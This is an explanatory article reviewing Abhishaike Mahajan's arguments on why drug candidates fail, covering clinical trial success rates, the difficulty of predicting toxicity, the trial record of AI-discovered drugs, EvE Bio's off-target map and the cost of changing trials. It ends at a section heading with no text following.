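# Abhishaike Mahajan on why drugs fail: toxicity, clinical trials and what AI can change

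## Where drug candidates fail, and what Mahajan claims

Drug development aims to turn a molecule with a promising effect into a medicine that regulators allow doctors to prescribe. It has two stages. In the preclinical stage, researchers pick a target, the molecule in the body (usually a protein) that they want a drug to act on, then design candidates and test them in computers, cells and animals. In the clinical stage, they test candidates in people, first for safety and then for effectiveness. More than nine in ten candidates that reach the clinical stage never become medicines.

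Abhishaike Mahajan, a machine-learning researcher who writes the newsletter Owl Posting, thinks drug development is stuck at the clinical stage. In *AI After Drug Development*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, he describes three jobs. He spent two and a half years at Anthem, an American health insurer, using a data set of 50 million clinical claims to predict who would develop a chronic condition within two years and which second drug would suit each diabetic patient. He then spent two and a half years at Dyno Therapeutics, redesigning the viruses that carry gene therapies into cells and testing them mainly in mice and monkeys. He now works at Noetik, which models tumours to predict which patients will respond to a cancer drug. Noetik has bet on the view he argues for, which gives him an interest in it, though he says he already held the view and it drew him to the job.

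Mahajan's essays are either "Arguments" or "Primers". In May 2025, in Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI*, he warned readers that he writes Arguments with "mildly more conviction than my actual opinion" and wants them read as persuasive essays. Primers are closer to reviews of a field. A reader should therefore discount the Arguments a little and can hold the Primers to a stricter standard.

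### From target to approval

After a company chooses a target, its chemists look for molecules that bind to it, adjust the best ones so that the body absorbs them well and clears them at a reasonable rate, and check for harm in cells and animals. Once the first person takes the drug, the company can no longer change the molecule. It can change only the dose, the choice of patients and the design of the trials, so if the molecule has a flaw, the company must work around it or give up.

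In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, Chancellor (2024) of Citeline, a company that sells data on drug pipelines, followed 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. A programme is one drug for one disease, so a drug tried in three diseases counts three times. The table shows his success rates and the usual length of a single trial.

| Stage | Purpose | Usual length of a trial | Share that pass | Left of 100 that enter Phase 1 |
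|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose, in a few dozen people | Several months to a year or so | 47.3% | 47 |
| Phase 2 | First signs of benefit, in up to a few hundred patients | Up to about two years | 28.0% | 13 |
| Phase 3 | Confirmation, in hundreds or thousands of patients | One to four years | 55.0% | 7 |
| Regulatory review | Decision on approval | About a year | 91.8% | 6.7 |

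Roughly fifteen programmes therefore enter Phase 1 for each approval. The success rate from Phase 1 to approval has been falling. It was 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021, according to earlier editions of the same analysis.

Mahajan gives 4 to 7 years for the preclinical stage and an average of 10.5 years for the clinical stage. The second figure matches the one that BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, published for 2011 to 2020. BIO's figure is for drugs that are approved, and it runs from Phase 1 to approval, including the regulator's review. Mahajan reads a little too much into it when he presents it as the time a company must wait to learn whether its preclinical work was any good. Most companies learn sooner, because most candidates fail in Phase 1 or Phase 2. The 4 to 7 years is best taken as a rule of thumb, because counts like BIO's and Chancellor's begin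 at Phase 1 and can't be used to check it.

The clinical figure has changed little since. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), by an executive at IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, gives 9.7 years for 2023, 8.9 for 2024 and 10 for 2025. Much of that time is not spent treating patients. Enrolment alone took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, and programmes sit idle between trials while companies decide whether to continue.

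Trials cost more as they enroll more patients. A Phase 1 trial usually costs between a few million dollars and a few tens of millions, while Phase 3 can cost hundreds of millions. Mahajan gives the example of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug on which Pfizer spent roughly $800 million before it failed in a Phase 3 trial of more than 15,000 people. Failures also make each approved drug more expensive. IQVIA's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* estimates that a company saves $383 million per approved drug if it raises its Phase 2 success rate from the median to the top quarter, and that a poor Phase 2 rate adds $821 million.

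### The claim

Mahajan told Asterisk that drug makers are rarely short of interesting ideas at the start, but "testing each one of those ideas is enormously expensive." He compares the business to shooting. A company can improve the shot by designing a better molecule, or improve its ability to shoot by getting better at finding out which drugs work in which people. He thinks the second matters much more, and that fewer people attempt it because nobody really knows how to do it well.

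He also says that success for work like Noetik's could mean cutting the failure rate of cancer drugs from 95% to 70%, which would let companies afford far more attempts. The 95% figure is sound, since Chancellor finds that 4.7% of cancer programmes entering Phase 1 reach approval. The 70% figure is very ambitious because it would require a 30% approval rate, about six times the present one. No field of medicine comes close to that today, and the highest rate in Chancellor's data is 19.1%, for haematology.

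Mahajan says that most of the problems in drug development relate to the clinical stage, and that people in his field are realising they do not need better preclinical research. Even if he is right on both points, better preclinical work could still lower the failure rate in trials. A drug may fail in Phase 2 because the company chose, years earlier, a target that has little to do with the disease.

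In the May 2025 essay, Mahajan quotes Brandon White, who founded a company that predicts toxicity, on the decisions that create the most value: choosing the right target, reducing toxicity, and predicting who will respond. Mahajan agrees and adds that the time to make them is almost entirely in the preclinical stage. This is hard to reconcile with his remark to Asterisk about preclinical research, unless "better preclinical research" means something like "more ways of making molecules". He also sees value in molecule design. He calls BindCraft, an AI tool for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, transformative for targets that scientists already understand well.

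Mahajan's claim is also better supported for molecules than for "ideas". Chancellor describes cancer research as crowded with fast followers, drugs that companies develop close behind a rival's. Such a field has plenty of molecules, but many of them may be variations on a few ideas.

Mahajan also sees obstacles outside the clinic. In September 2024 he argued that chemical synthesis limits what AI can do for small-molecule drugs. A researcher who designs a protein can order the matching DNA and let cells make the protein. Small molecules have no such universal machinery, so each needs its own recipe. Chemists took nine years to work out how to make the antibiotic erythromycin A from scratch. A generative model can propose thousands of molecules for a target, but a laboratory with an ordinary budget may be unable to make 99% of them. Some readers replied that robots would soon fix this. *Robots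 Won't Solve Organic Synthesis* (2024), whose writer had commented on Mahajan's draft, counters that choosing the right reactions is hard, running them is even harder, and both need new science.

In *A 2026 look at three bio-ML opinions I had in 2024*, Mahajan (2026) marked his prediction as correct "in a contrived sense". Models that predict chemical reactions still sometimes propose products a chemist would find preposterous. But the supplier Enamine now lists about 83 billion compounds it can make within two or three weeks, up from about 40 billion when he first wrote. If that collection already contains the useful drugs, a model only has to search it, and he now wonders whether the difficulty of making other compounds holds anyone back.

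Mahajan's argument about synthesis is more compatible with his claim about the clinic than it first appears. Under the 2024 essay on Owl Posting, a reader objected that finding and making early molecules costs almost nothing compared with the rest of development. Someone who appears to be Mahajan agreed, and explained that the essay was about the problems of companies that rely heavily on AI to invent molecules. Synthesis slows those companies down, even though he considers that step cheap.

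### Toxicity, efficacy and money

About 89% of new drugs fail in human trials, and about half of those failures come from unanticipated toxicity, according to a study quoted in Mahajan's 2024 Owl Posting article, *A primer on why computational predictive toxicology is hard*.

The 89% failure rate is close to the 2014 benchmark, when 10.4% of programmes reached approval, but is now somewhat too low. The claim that toxicity causes half of these failures is more doubtful. At Chancellor's rates, of every hundred programmes, 53 stop in Phase 1, 34 in Phase 2, six in Phase 3 and fewer than one at review. Toxicity would have to cause about 47 of these failures to account for half. That would mean nearly nine-tenths of the Phase 1 failures, or else a large share of those in Phase 2, which is the first proper test of efficacy (whether the drug produces the intended benefit).

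Phase 1 has also changed. More than 75% of programmes passed it in 2006–08, but fewer than 40% did in 2021–23. Drugs can hardly have become that much more toxic in fifteen years. According to Chancellor, Phase 1 used to be a safety check in healthy volunteers, but companies now often enrol patients, look for early signs of benefit and drop the drugs that show none. Many Phase 1 failures are therefore failures of efficacy. Half looks too high for toxicity's share of failures in today's pipeline, though success rates by phase aren't enough to determine the true share.

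Companies drop some drugs for neither reason. Chancellor calls the lack of market potential a leading cause of discontinuation, especially in crowded cancer fields where only the most distinctive drugs will sell. Mahajan's May 2025 essay includes a fictional case close to this, in which a drug with good results shows a safety signal in one group of patients, and the finance team doubts that it deserves more money if it loses its broad market. Mahajan doesn't say whether the investors stop paying or tell the company to continue with Phase 3. If they stop, the company could honestly report the failure as either toxicity or a commercial decision.

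This is much of why counts by cause disagree. A tally that covers only Phases 2 and 3 will tend to put efficacy first, since those trials measure it, while one that adds Phase 1 or withdrawals after approval will give toxicity more weight. The reasons usually come from the companies, which have investors to think about and may cite "strategic priorities" when a drug did not work. The two medical causes, toxicity and lack of efficacy, also overlap. A drug may work only at doses that are unsafe, but whoever records the failure has to choose one cause.

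Mahajan's broad claim holds for almost any breakdown of failures by cause, because toxicity and weak efficacy both show up in trials. The breakdown matters more for deciding what to do about the failures. Better toxicity prediction would help a great deal if toxicity causes half of all candidates to fail, and less if it causes a quarter to fail. No model of the human body will prevent the failure of a drug that works but reaches the market after a rival.

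### The record of AI-designed drugs

Drugs designed or found with AI offer a more direct test. If the main shortage were of molecules, better ways of making them should lead to more success in trials.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) was the first count to get wide attention. It covered the pipelines of biotechnology companies built around AI and reported success rates of 80–90% in Phase 1 and about 40% in Phase 2. These rates are based on few molecules. *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development* reports that by December 2023, 21 of 24 molecules had passed Phase 1 and 4 of 10 had passed Phase 2. It gives historical averages of roughly 40–65% for Phase 1 and 30–40% for Phase 2.

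With samples this small, chance can greatly affect the success rates. A standard 95% confidence interval for 21 out of 24 is about 69% to 96%, which is still above the historical range. The interval for 4 out of 10 is about 17% to 69%, so the Phase 2 result is compatible with AI drugs doing much worse than ordinary ones, or about twice as well.

A second count two years later gave similar results. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared AI-enabled programmes at small companies with other programmes at similar companies of the same size. Over the latest three years, the AI-enabled programmes had a 75% success rate in Phase 1, well above that of the other programmes, and a similar success rate to theirs in Phase 2. Too few programmes had been through Phase 3 to compare. Roland describes the AI group as relatively small, and the success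 rate of the industry as a whole had not changed.

If the pattern of a high success rate in Phase 1 and an ordinary one in Phase 2 is real, it suggests that AI helps to make molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates, but does not yet help much with knowing whether acting on a given target will make patients better. That fits how companies have used it. In most of the programmes Roland describes, AI designed a molecule for a target that scientists already knew. Smaller groups used AI to find the target, or to choose the disease or the patients.

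A high Phase 1 pass rate might only mean that AI companies drop fewer weak drugs at that stage, which other companies now use to screen them out. A small firm with one drug and impatient investors has a strong incentive to continue. Roland reasonably answers that if AI companies were advancing weak drugs, those drugs should fail in Phase 2 more often than other companies' drugs, and they do not. His comparison with firms of similar size also supports his answer. But with so few programmes, a modest drop in the Phase 2 success rate would be hard to detect.

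Taken at face value, the Phase 1 advantage is useful. Raising the Phase 1 success rate in Chancellor's figures from 47.3% to 75%, with the later phases unchanged, would increase the success rate from Phase 1 to approval from 6.7% to about 10.6%. Doubling the Phase 2 rate instead would increase it to 13.4%. The record therefore supports Mahajan on where the larger gain lies, but it also suggests that preclinical work can prevent some failures in the clinic, which he somewhat plays down in his remarks to Asterisk.

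The most advanced candidate, zasocitinib, is a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. Its discoverers used software that combines physical simulation with machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. It blocks a protein called TYK2, as does Sotyktu, an older pill that Bristol Myers Squibb launched in 2022. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), a head-to-head trial found that after 16 weeks 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 14% on Sotyktu, with similar tolerability. Since both drugs have the same target, the better result came from the molecule, which counts against the view that the world has enough molecules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is due to decide on zasocitinib's approval in mid-March 2027.

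Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. Its maker used AI to pick the target as well as to design the molecule. On 9 September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. If that trial succeeds, it will be evidence that AI can help with the choice of target. The Phase 2 figures suggest that AI has so far done little to improve that choice.

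## Why toxicity is hard to predict: the 2024 primer and later data

Predictive toxicology tries to forecast from a molecule's structure whether it will harm people, so that a company can drop a harmful molecule before paying for a trial. Mahajan's Owl Posting primer of 5 May 2024 explains why the problem is not nearly solved. He came to the field as an outsider and had expected otherwise, because harm seemed cruder than benefit and so easier for a computer to spot. He gets the pharmacology of two examples wrong, but these errors don't undermine his main argument.

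### What counts as toxic

Toxicologists have standard measures such as LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. Mahajan considers these a great oversimplification. The harm a drug does depends on the dose, whether the patient swallows, inhales or injects it, how long treatment lasts, and the patient. Doubling the dose does not necessarily double the harm, and a dose that is safe for a week may not be safe for years.

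Someone also has to decide which harms matter. Patients will often put up with nausea from a drug that helps them. Mahajan says liver failure and birth defects would be unacceptable at any dose, but that standard is too strict. An overdose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) can destroy the liver, yet shops sell it without a prescription because ordinary doses are safe. Thalidomide causes severe birth defects, but doctors still prescribe it for a blood cancer.

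Mahajan calls the FDA's approach "vibe-based" because its reviewers weigh results from cells, animals and people and reach a verdict that some doctors then dispute. That is a little unfair, since a risk to the liver may be worth taking in a cancer drug but not in a hay fever pill, and a fixed threshold would serve patients badly. But judging drugs case by case leaves anyone building a model without a single set of right answers to train it on.

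### Better models, poor data

The simplest way to avoid toxicity is to keep a list of toxicophores, molecular fragments that tend to cause toxicity, and design drugs without them. Mahajan gives the example of nitroaromatic compounds, which have a nitro group attached to a ring of carbon atoms.

The next step was the "quantitative structure-activity relationship", or QSAR. A researcher describes each molecule with numbers, such as its counts of atoms and bonds, and fits a statistical model that relates those numbers to measured toxicity. Over time researchers added properties such as solubility in water and binding to certain enzymes. Neural networks then removed the need to choose the numbers by hand, because they take in the molecule's two- or three-dimensional structure and learn which features matter.

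Mahajan found that all this had brought only modest gains. In a March 2024 paper, transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, beat simpler QSAR models, but he saw nothing in it like the leap that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold made in predicting protein shapes. He blames much of this on the data.

| Dataset | Size in the 2024 primer | What it records | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinTox | 1,478 molecules | Whether a clinical trial found the drug toxic, yes or no | The organ affected and the kind of damage |
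| Tox21 and ToxCast | About 15,000 molecules | Dozens of tests on receptors, stress responses and cell death | Effects on a whole body |
| TOXRIC | More than 100,000 molecules | Fifteen categories of toxicity, including acute poisoning and cancer | Many of the labels, and the biological cause of the harm |

ClinTox comes closest to measuring what a drug company wants to know, but it is the smallest dataset. Tox21 and ToxCast are ten times larger, but their results come from laboratory tests. Cells in a dish may react to a compound that the gut would barely absorb, or to a concentration far higher than the blood would ever carry. A model could predict every Tox21 result correctly and still predict trial results poorly.

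The datasets also contain plain errors. Mahajan cites a list by Pat Walters, a computational chemist who writes about benchmarks. Some chemical structures are invalid, so standard software cannot read them. Some molecules appear twice with contradictory labels. Compilers have merged results from different laboratories without standardising them, and the split between training and test molecules is often poorly defined. A poor split can make a model look better than it is, because a model trained on near-copies of the test molecules can do well from memory.

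A correct label may still group together cases that differ in important ways, which researchers in medical imaging call hidden stratification. A single diagnosis on a chest X-ray can cover several conditions with very different outcomes, and a model that learns only the diagnosis will not separate them. Mahajan gives the example of two imaginary drugs that damage the eye. One causes the immune system to attack the eye, which doctors might manage by suppressing the immune response. The other poisons the eye's cells directly, so its makers would have to rethink the drug. A dataset that labels both as "eye toxicity" does not train a model to distinguish them.

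More data might eventually solve this, but Mahajan would prefer richer data. He suggests photographing cells two, eight and 24 hours after exposure to a compound, and having an image model learn the types of damage from the images. The biotechnology company Recursion already had a model for microscope images, Phenom-Beta, but he admits that Recursion had not promoted it for toxicity, which he thinks may be a bad sign.

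### How accurate a test has to be

Suppose a company has 1,000 drug candidates, 100 of which are toxic. Its toxicity test has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of the toxic molecules, and 90% specificity, meaning it clears 90% of the safe ones. The test flags 90 of the 100 toxic molecules and 90 of the 900 safe ones, so half of its 180 warnings are wrong.

The usefulness of such a test depends on how valuable each safe molecule is. Only ten of the 820 molecules that pass are toxic, so the test reduces the toxic share from 10% to 1.2%. Early in a project, when designs are cheap, that is well worth the loss of 90 safe molecules. If Mahajan is right that the industry has plenty of molecules, it should be willing to use quite imperfect tests at this stage. But a company that has spent five years on one candidate will not want to abandon it over a warning that is as likely to be wrong as right.

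Rare harms are even harder to predict. If only ten of the 1,000 molecules were toxic, the same test would flag 108, and 99 of those would be safe.

### The same drug in different people

Toxicity is also hard to predict, Mahajan writes, because it depends on the patient as well as the molecule. People process drugs differently, and much of the variation he describes comes from genes for the enzymes that break drugs down. One of these enzymes, CYP2D6, breaks down many common medicines. "Poor metabolizers" have little or no working CYP2D6, while "ultrarapid metabolizers" have unusually high CYP2D6 activity.

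His example is the painkiller codeine, whose risks are the opposite of the ones he describes. He writes that poor metabolizers can end up with much higher exposure to drugs like codeine, and that ultrarapid metabolizers may clear a drug before it can help them. But most of codeine's effect comes from morphine, and the body needs CYP2D6 to convert codeine into morphine. According to *Pharmacogenomics and Opioid Efficacy in Sickle Cell Disease*, poor metabolizers may get too little pain relief, while ultrarapid metabolizers can produce toxic amounts of morphine from a standard dose. *The Pharmacogenomics of Opioid Response in Cancer Pain* describes children who died because their breathing failed, and nursing infants who died because their mothers were ultrarapid metabolizers. Prescribing guidelines advise both poor and ultrarapid metabolizers to avoid codeine.

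For some drugs the roles switch, because the enzyme turns the drug into something stronger. Mahajan's primer says this happens when the product is weaker, which a reader rightly questioned under the primer. By July 2025, Mahajan was citing codeine as a drug that the body turns into the more effective morphine.

The corrected example supports his point about machine learning. The same pill can do nothing for one patient and kill another. If a dataset records only "toxic" or "not toxic" and omits the patient's genes, even an ideal model will have to treat the difference between these patients as noise.

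Sequencing everyone in a toxicity dataset would cost too much, so Mahajan wonders whether insurance claims and health records could help. A patient's race, illnesses and allergies might together provide weak evidence about the relevant genes. Mahajan, who knows this kind of data from his years at Anthem, warns that the field has a record of overpromising. Ancestry alone is a weak guide. According to the review of cancer pain, 1–5% of Europeans and up to 28% of some Ethiopian populations are ultrarapid metabolizers, so even in those Ethiopian populations nearly three-quarters of people are not. A genetic test is a much better guide for codeine, but doctors can use one only because pharmacologists already know which gene matters. They may not know this for a new compound.

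### Drugs in combination

Patients also take drugs together. Mahajan reports that 10% to 50% of people, depending on age, take five or more medicines, and that in one study of such patients up to 77% had at least one severe adverse effect from an interaction. That figure seems too high for actual harm, and is more plausibly the share of patients whose prescriptions included a potentially severe interaction.

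He illustrates the danger with aspirin and warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. In his account, the two compete to bind to the same blood proteins, so aspirin leaves more warfarin free to act, and the patient bleeds. Taking the two together does increase bleeding. *Assessment of an Intervention to Reduce Aspirin Prescribing for Patients Receiving Warfarin* covers 6,738 adults on warfarin who had no clear need for aspirin. Clinics that worked to take such patients off aspirin saw less bleeding and no increase in clots.

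Mahajan's explanation is more doubtful, though the systematic review *Understanding Drug Interactions in Antiplatelet Therapy for Atherosclerotic Vascular Disease* also gives it. *Advancing drug-drug interactions research* says competition for blood proteins is seldom a major cause of serious interactions, because the body usually responds by clearing the freed drug faster. The warfarin label on file at the FDA gives a simpler reason. Aspirin stops platelets from clumping and can make the stomach and gut bleed, while warfarin reduces the supply of clotting factors. A patient on both drugs has two parts of the clotting system impaired and may also have an ulcer.

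This makes one of Mahajan's more hopeful ideas seem more plausible, that models might learn to predict drug interactions as a by-product of learning about single drugs. Similarly, AlphaFold2 was trained on single protein chains but also predicted the structures of multi-chain complexes fairly well. If warfarin and aspirin together cause bleeding mostly because their separate effects add up, good data on each drug alone could be enough to predict the bleeding.

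Other interactions will be harder to predict. Mahajan quotes an account of fifteen patients who died after taking the antiviral drug sorivudine. Gut bacteria converted the drug into a compound that made a type of chemotherapy more toxic. The harm required all three together, though Mahajan presents it as a case about gut bacteria. The interaction datasets he found covered only a few hundred molecules and often counted untested pairs as safe.

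### EvE Bio's map of off-target effects

An off-target effect is a drug's action on a molecule other than its intended target. If researchers knew all the off-target effects of every drug, they might learn which effects lead to harm. Mahajan's July 2025 Owl Posting article, *Mapping the off-target effects of every FDA-approved drug in existence (EvE Bio)*, describes a non-profit that is collecting this data.

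EvE Bio began with about 13,000 FDA-approved products and excluded creams, inhalants, nutrients and similar products. That left about 1,600 small-molecule drugs, of which it could obtain and test 1,397. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, but drugs act on relatively few of the proteins these encode. EvE started with G protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs), which sit on the cell surface and pass signals inward, and nuclear receptors, which work inside the cell and switch genes on or off. About 35% of approved drugs target GPCRs and 13% target nuclear receptors. When Mahajan wrote, EvE had covered 56 GPCRs and 29 nuclear receptors.

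For nuclear receptors, EvE attaches one fluorescent tag to the receptor and another to a partner protein. When a drug activates the receptor, the two proteins come together and the tags give off a signal. For GPCRs, it uses living cells, in which an activated receptor sets off a chain of reactions that changes the colour of a dye. A separate experiment tests whether a drug blocks the receptor. Because a dead cell can look like a cell with a blocked receptor, EvE also measures the cells' production of ATP, the molecule they use for energy. It tests every drug at three concentrations and retests the promising ones at eleven. According to EvE Bio, only about 1% of the results show any activity.

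Much of the data's value comes from its records of inactivity, since public databases tend to contain only successes. Mahajan says the May 2025 release covers 237,490 combinations of drug, concentration and receptor. In its announcement, EvE Bio (2025) instead counts combinations of drug, receptor and mode (activating or blocking). This must be right, because 1,397 drugs times 85 receptors times two modes is exactly 237,490.

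Mahajan argues that no company would produce this map. Companies make money from drugs that work, so they study other effects only when those effects threaten the drug. He cites a survey of 18 large companies, which routinely tested each new candidate against 11 to 104 possible off-targets, with a median of about 45. Together they tested for 763, but only 12% of these were tested by more than a third of the companies. Novartis has published a large set of results covering 105 targets, but Mahajan, drawing on a conversation with EvE's co-founder Bill Busa, says such sets consist almost entirely of proteins already well known for causing harm. A company that explored more widely would keep its findings from competitors.

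Mahajan posted the essay to the forum Hacker News in October 2025 under the username abhishaike. One commenter, irritated by it, wrote that drug companies care a great deal about off-target effects and that a bad result can end a programme. Mahajan could fairly answer that his essay describes screening for these effects, and that the map is also meant for finding new uses for old drugs. Another commenter, who works in drug discovery, sided with him and said that companies' knowledge of their drugs is usually fragmented.

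The first commenter also asked whether it matters that a drug acts on a receptor found only in the brain if the drug never gets there. Mahajan replied that no biological dataset accounts for everything. That is true, but the objection is serious for toxicity because a drug does harm only if enough of it reaches the place where it can act. Companies have the same difficulty with their own panels. Bender, a Cambridge researcher who has analysed such data, says that they routinely screen against these proteins but still lack good figures for how much each one raises the risk of side effects in people.

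Mahajan doubts that the map will soon help to predict toxicity. He expects the early benefits to be new uses for old drugs, a way for companies to check their models and, less certainly, drugs designed to act on several targets. EvE is more hopeful. The first question listed in EvE Bio's *The Pharmome Map* (2025) is which patterns of activity go with particular adverse events.

Mahajan's caution seems right for now, partly because nearly all the drugs EvE has tested are approved and so have already passed the trials that remove the most toxic candidates. Busa told Mahajan that EvE might later add drugs that failed in Phase 3, a group that includes torcetrapib. EvE also tests each drug only as sold, though it plans to test what the body turns the drug into. Until then, the map will miss harms like the liver injury caused by NAPQI, which the body makes from acetaminophen.

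The map has grown a good deal since the essay. Drug Target Review's *From fragments to maps*, by EvE's chief executive and its partners, reports more than 476,000 tested interactions across 207 targets, now including protein kinases, enzymes especially important in cancer. The library is still 1,397 compounds. In *Data Release #9 Now Including 7TM G Protein Pathway Data*, EvE's mlfearon announced a later release that lists 25 more targets, though at least one of them, the receptor PTH1R, had already appeared in the second release. Busa had expected to finish about 200 GPCRs and 40 nuclear receptors by the end of 2025, which proved too optimistic. For 2026, EvE planned to roughly triple the number of GPCRs and kinases it covers.

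### New molecules and new tests

One reader of the primer rejected its starting point, arguing that toxicity is often as precise as a drug's intended effect and happens when a molecule fits a protein its designers never considered. A new drug may resemble nothing in the training data. AlphaFold had an easier task, since proteins are built from the same 20 or so amino acids, while the range of possible drugs is vast. The reader had more faith in models based on physics. Researchers could use the structures of proteins they want a drug to avoid to calculate whether it would bind to them. This would need enormous computing power, and the reader knew of nobody doing it at scale.

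The objection about new molecules is strong, and it suggests that a larger ClinTox would help less than its size implied. Physics offers a way around the problem because its laws also apply to molecules nobody has made before. But it can help predict only whether a drug binds. Researchers would still need to know how much of the drug reaches the protein, what the body turns it into and whether the binding does any harm, which is where Bender finds the evidence thin.

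Mahajan quotes Brandon White on the value of reducing toxicity. Axiom Bio, which White co-founded, works on a narrower problem. It studies how compounds affect human liver cells and trains models to predict liver injury in patients. Focusing on one organ makes the label less vague than "toxic", but hidden stratification remains because some drugs poison liver cells directly, while others provoke an immune attack on them that may not show up in tests on liver cells alone. The most convincing test of such a model would be to forecast the results of unfinished trials.

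American policy has become more favorable to these methods. Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests in December 2022, and in April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase many of them out. Mahajan's primer reports that animal studies had identified only 19% of 93 serious harms that emerged after drugs reached the market. This figure supports the change less than it seems to, because the sample leaves out most of the dangers that animal studies catch. When an animal study reveals a serious danger, the company usually drops the drug before it reaches the market.

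The FDA's plan starts with monoclonal antibodies, large proteins that living cells produce. Animal tests often predict their toxicity poorly, because an antibody designed for a human protein may not recognise the animal version. But models that work from chemical structure are not an obvious replacement. In the comments on Owl Posting, someone who appears to be Mahajan guessed that developers of a small molecule already have all the information they need to work out its toxicity. The commenter was less sure about antibodies and other biological drugs, because they can clump together during manufacture and the way they are delivered can cause inflammation.

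## Why AI advice comes too late for drugs in trials: the May 2025 argument

Mahajan first set out to argue that a company that cannot foresee harm before its trials begin might still use AI to interpret the results as they arrive. He drafted about 7,400 words, then grew uneasy because all his drug work had been preclinical, and he feared he was wrongly applying preclinical thinking to trials. He asked publicly for help and spoke to five people: two at a life-sciences consultancy, one in pharmaceutical quality assurance, a scientist at a large drug company and the head of a start-up that makes AI agents for the industry. They told him that AI probably wouldn't help much at the clinical stage, and he reversed the essay's argument.

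The version he published on Owl Posting keeps the draft's fictional case. A start-up's drug for a rare inflammatory condition has done well in Phase 2, and the executives are about to approve Phase 3. Then the head of clinical development reports that patients who started the trial with high levels of a protein called HGF had nearly three times as many serious adverse events. The trial was too small to show whether the difference is real. Every proposed check has a flaw. Tests on cells won't persuade the FDA, and another small trial would take money the company doesn't have and delay approval by two years.

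In the draft, an AI model monitoring the meeting identified usable blood serum that the company still had from 38 patients, 12 of them with high HGF, and suggested testing it for signs of blood vessel damage, for about $14,000. In the published version, Mahajan writes that nobody would want the suggestion, because budgets, staff, statistical plans and regulators' timelines already determine most of what happens in a trial, and when something goes wrong, the executives mainly ask whether the drug is still worth the money.

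### What advice is worth

Mahajan treats a drug company as an investor with a portfolio. Each drug has a chance of success T, would bring in Z if it succeeded, and costs Y to develop, so its expected value is T × Z − Y. To be useful, AI must raise T, lower Y or give a better estimate of Z. He argues that at the clinical stage, advice that raises T tends to raise Y or reduce Z. Follow-up tests add to Y, excluding patients reduces Z, and dropping the drug eliminates Z.

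Suppose, using invented figures, that T is 50%, Z is $2 billion and Y is $300 million. The expected value is $700 million. If the company follows an AI tool's recommendation to leave out the high-HGF patients, T rises to 60%, but Z falls to $1.4 billion and Y rises by $10 million. The expected value falls to $530 million, even though the drug is more likely to succeed.

But this assumes that the company's original estimate of T was correct. If the harm is real and T for the whole group is only 10%, treating everyone loses $100 million on average, so reliable advice to stop is worth $100 million.

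The decision then depends on how far the company can trust the warning. Suppose it doesn't know whether T is 50% or 10%. If it can only treat everyone or stop, it should stop only when it is at least 87.5% sure of the lower figure, because it would lose $700 million by stopping wrongly but $100 million by continuing wrongly. If it can also exclude the subgroup and still expect $530 million, it should do so once the chance of the lower figure passes about 21%. Mahajan's fictional company can't do this, since its finance team thinks the drug isn't worth selling to a narrower group. It needs near certainty, and 38 blood samples can't provide that. A company whose drug had a bigger market could be justified in acting on much weaker evidence.

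The calculation also assumes that stopping a trial is worth nothing. That is reasonable for a start-up with one drug, which may then have to close, but a large company can spend the $300 million on something else. Mahajan grants that avoiding a failure can be worth as much as a modest success. He replies that executives face sunk costs, fixed timelines and the need to keep up morale, and that companies have run some trials mainly to keep investors and staff confident while they looked for something better. These pressures explain why a company might ignore good advice, but they are a weaker reason to think the advice has no value, particularly as money already spent shouldn't count in Y at all.

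### Changing a trial

Acting on the advice also takes time. Mahajan says that to exclude the high-HGF patients, the company would have to amend the trial's protocol, the document that sets out who takes part and what happens to them. It would need new approvals from ethics boards, new consent forms at every site, retrained staff and perhaps new contracts. He puts the cost at $150,000 to $300,000 and the delay at three to six months, at minimum.

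*The Impact of Protocol Amendments on Clinical Trial Performance and Cost* (Getz, Stergiopoulos and colleagues, 2016), a study from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, found that a substantial amendment had a median direct cost of $141,000 in Phase 2 and $535,000 in Phase 3. Mahajan's cost range therefore fits Phase 2 but is low for Phase 3, the phase in his story. His estimate of the delay looks about right. *Doubling Down on Protocol Amendments and Deviations*, an article in Pharmaceutical Outsourcing by the head of a Tufts team, reports that one Phase 3 amendment adds three months.

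The delay costs far more than the fee. Smith, DiMasi and Getz (2025), in *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development*, estimate that each day of delay loses about $800,000 in sales on average, and that a Phase 3 trial costs $55,716 a day to run. A delay of three to six months would then lose $72 million to $144 million in sales and add $5 million to $10 million in running costs. The sales figure overstates the loss, since the drug may fail anyway, sales are not profit, and a drug for a rare disease may sell less than the average, but even a tenth of that figure would be far more than the fee.

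Mahajan's story is a poor example of the problem, though, because its Phase 3 trial hasn't started. The company could write the exclusion into the protocol from the beginning and avoid much of the retraining and renegotiation. Companies also change their plans more often than his account suggests. In *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact*, Getz, Smith, Botto and colleagues (2024) looked at 950 protocols and found that 76% had at least one amendment, with an average of 3.3 per protocol. The main reasons were requests from regulators and changes of strategy. An amendment takes 260 days from spotting the need to the last approval, but trial sites can carry on under the old version in the meantime.

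### The exception for paperwork, and the replies

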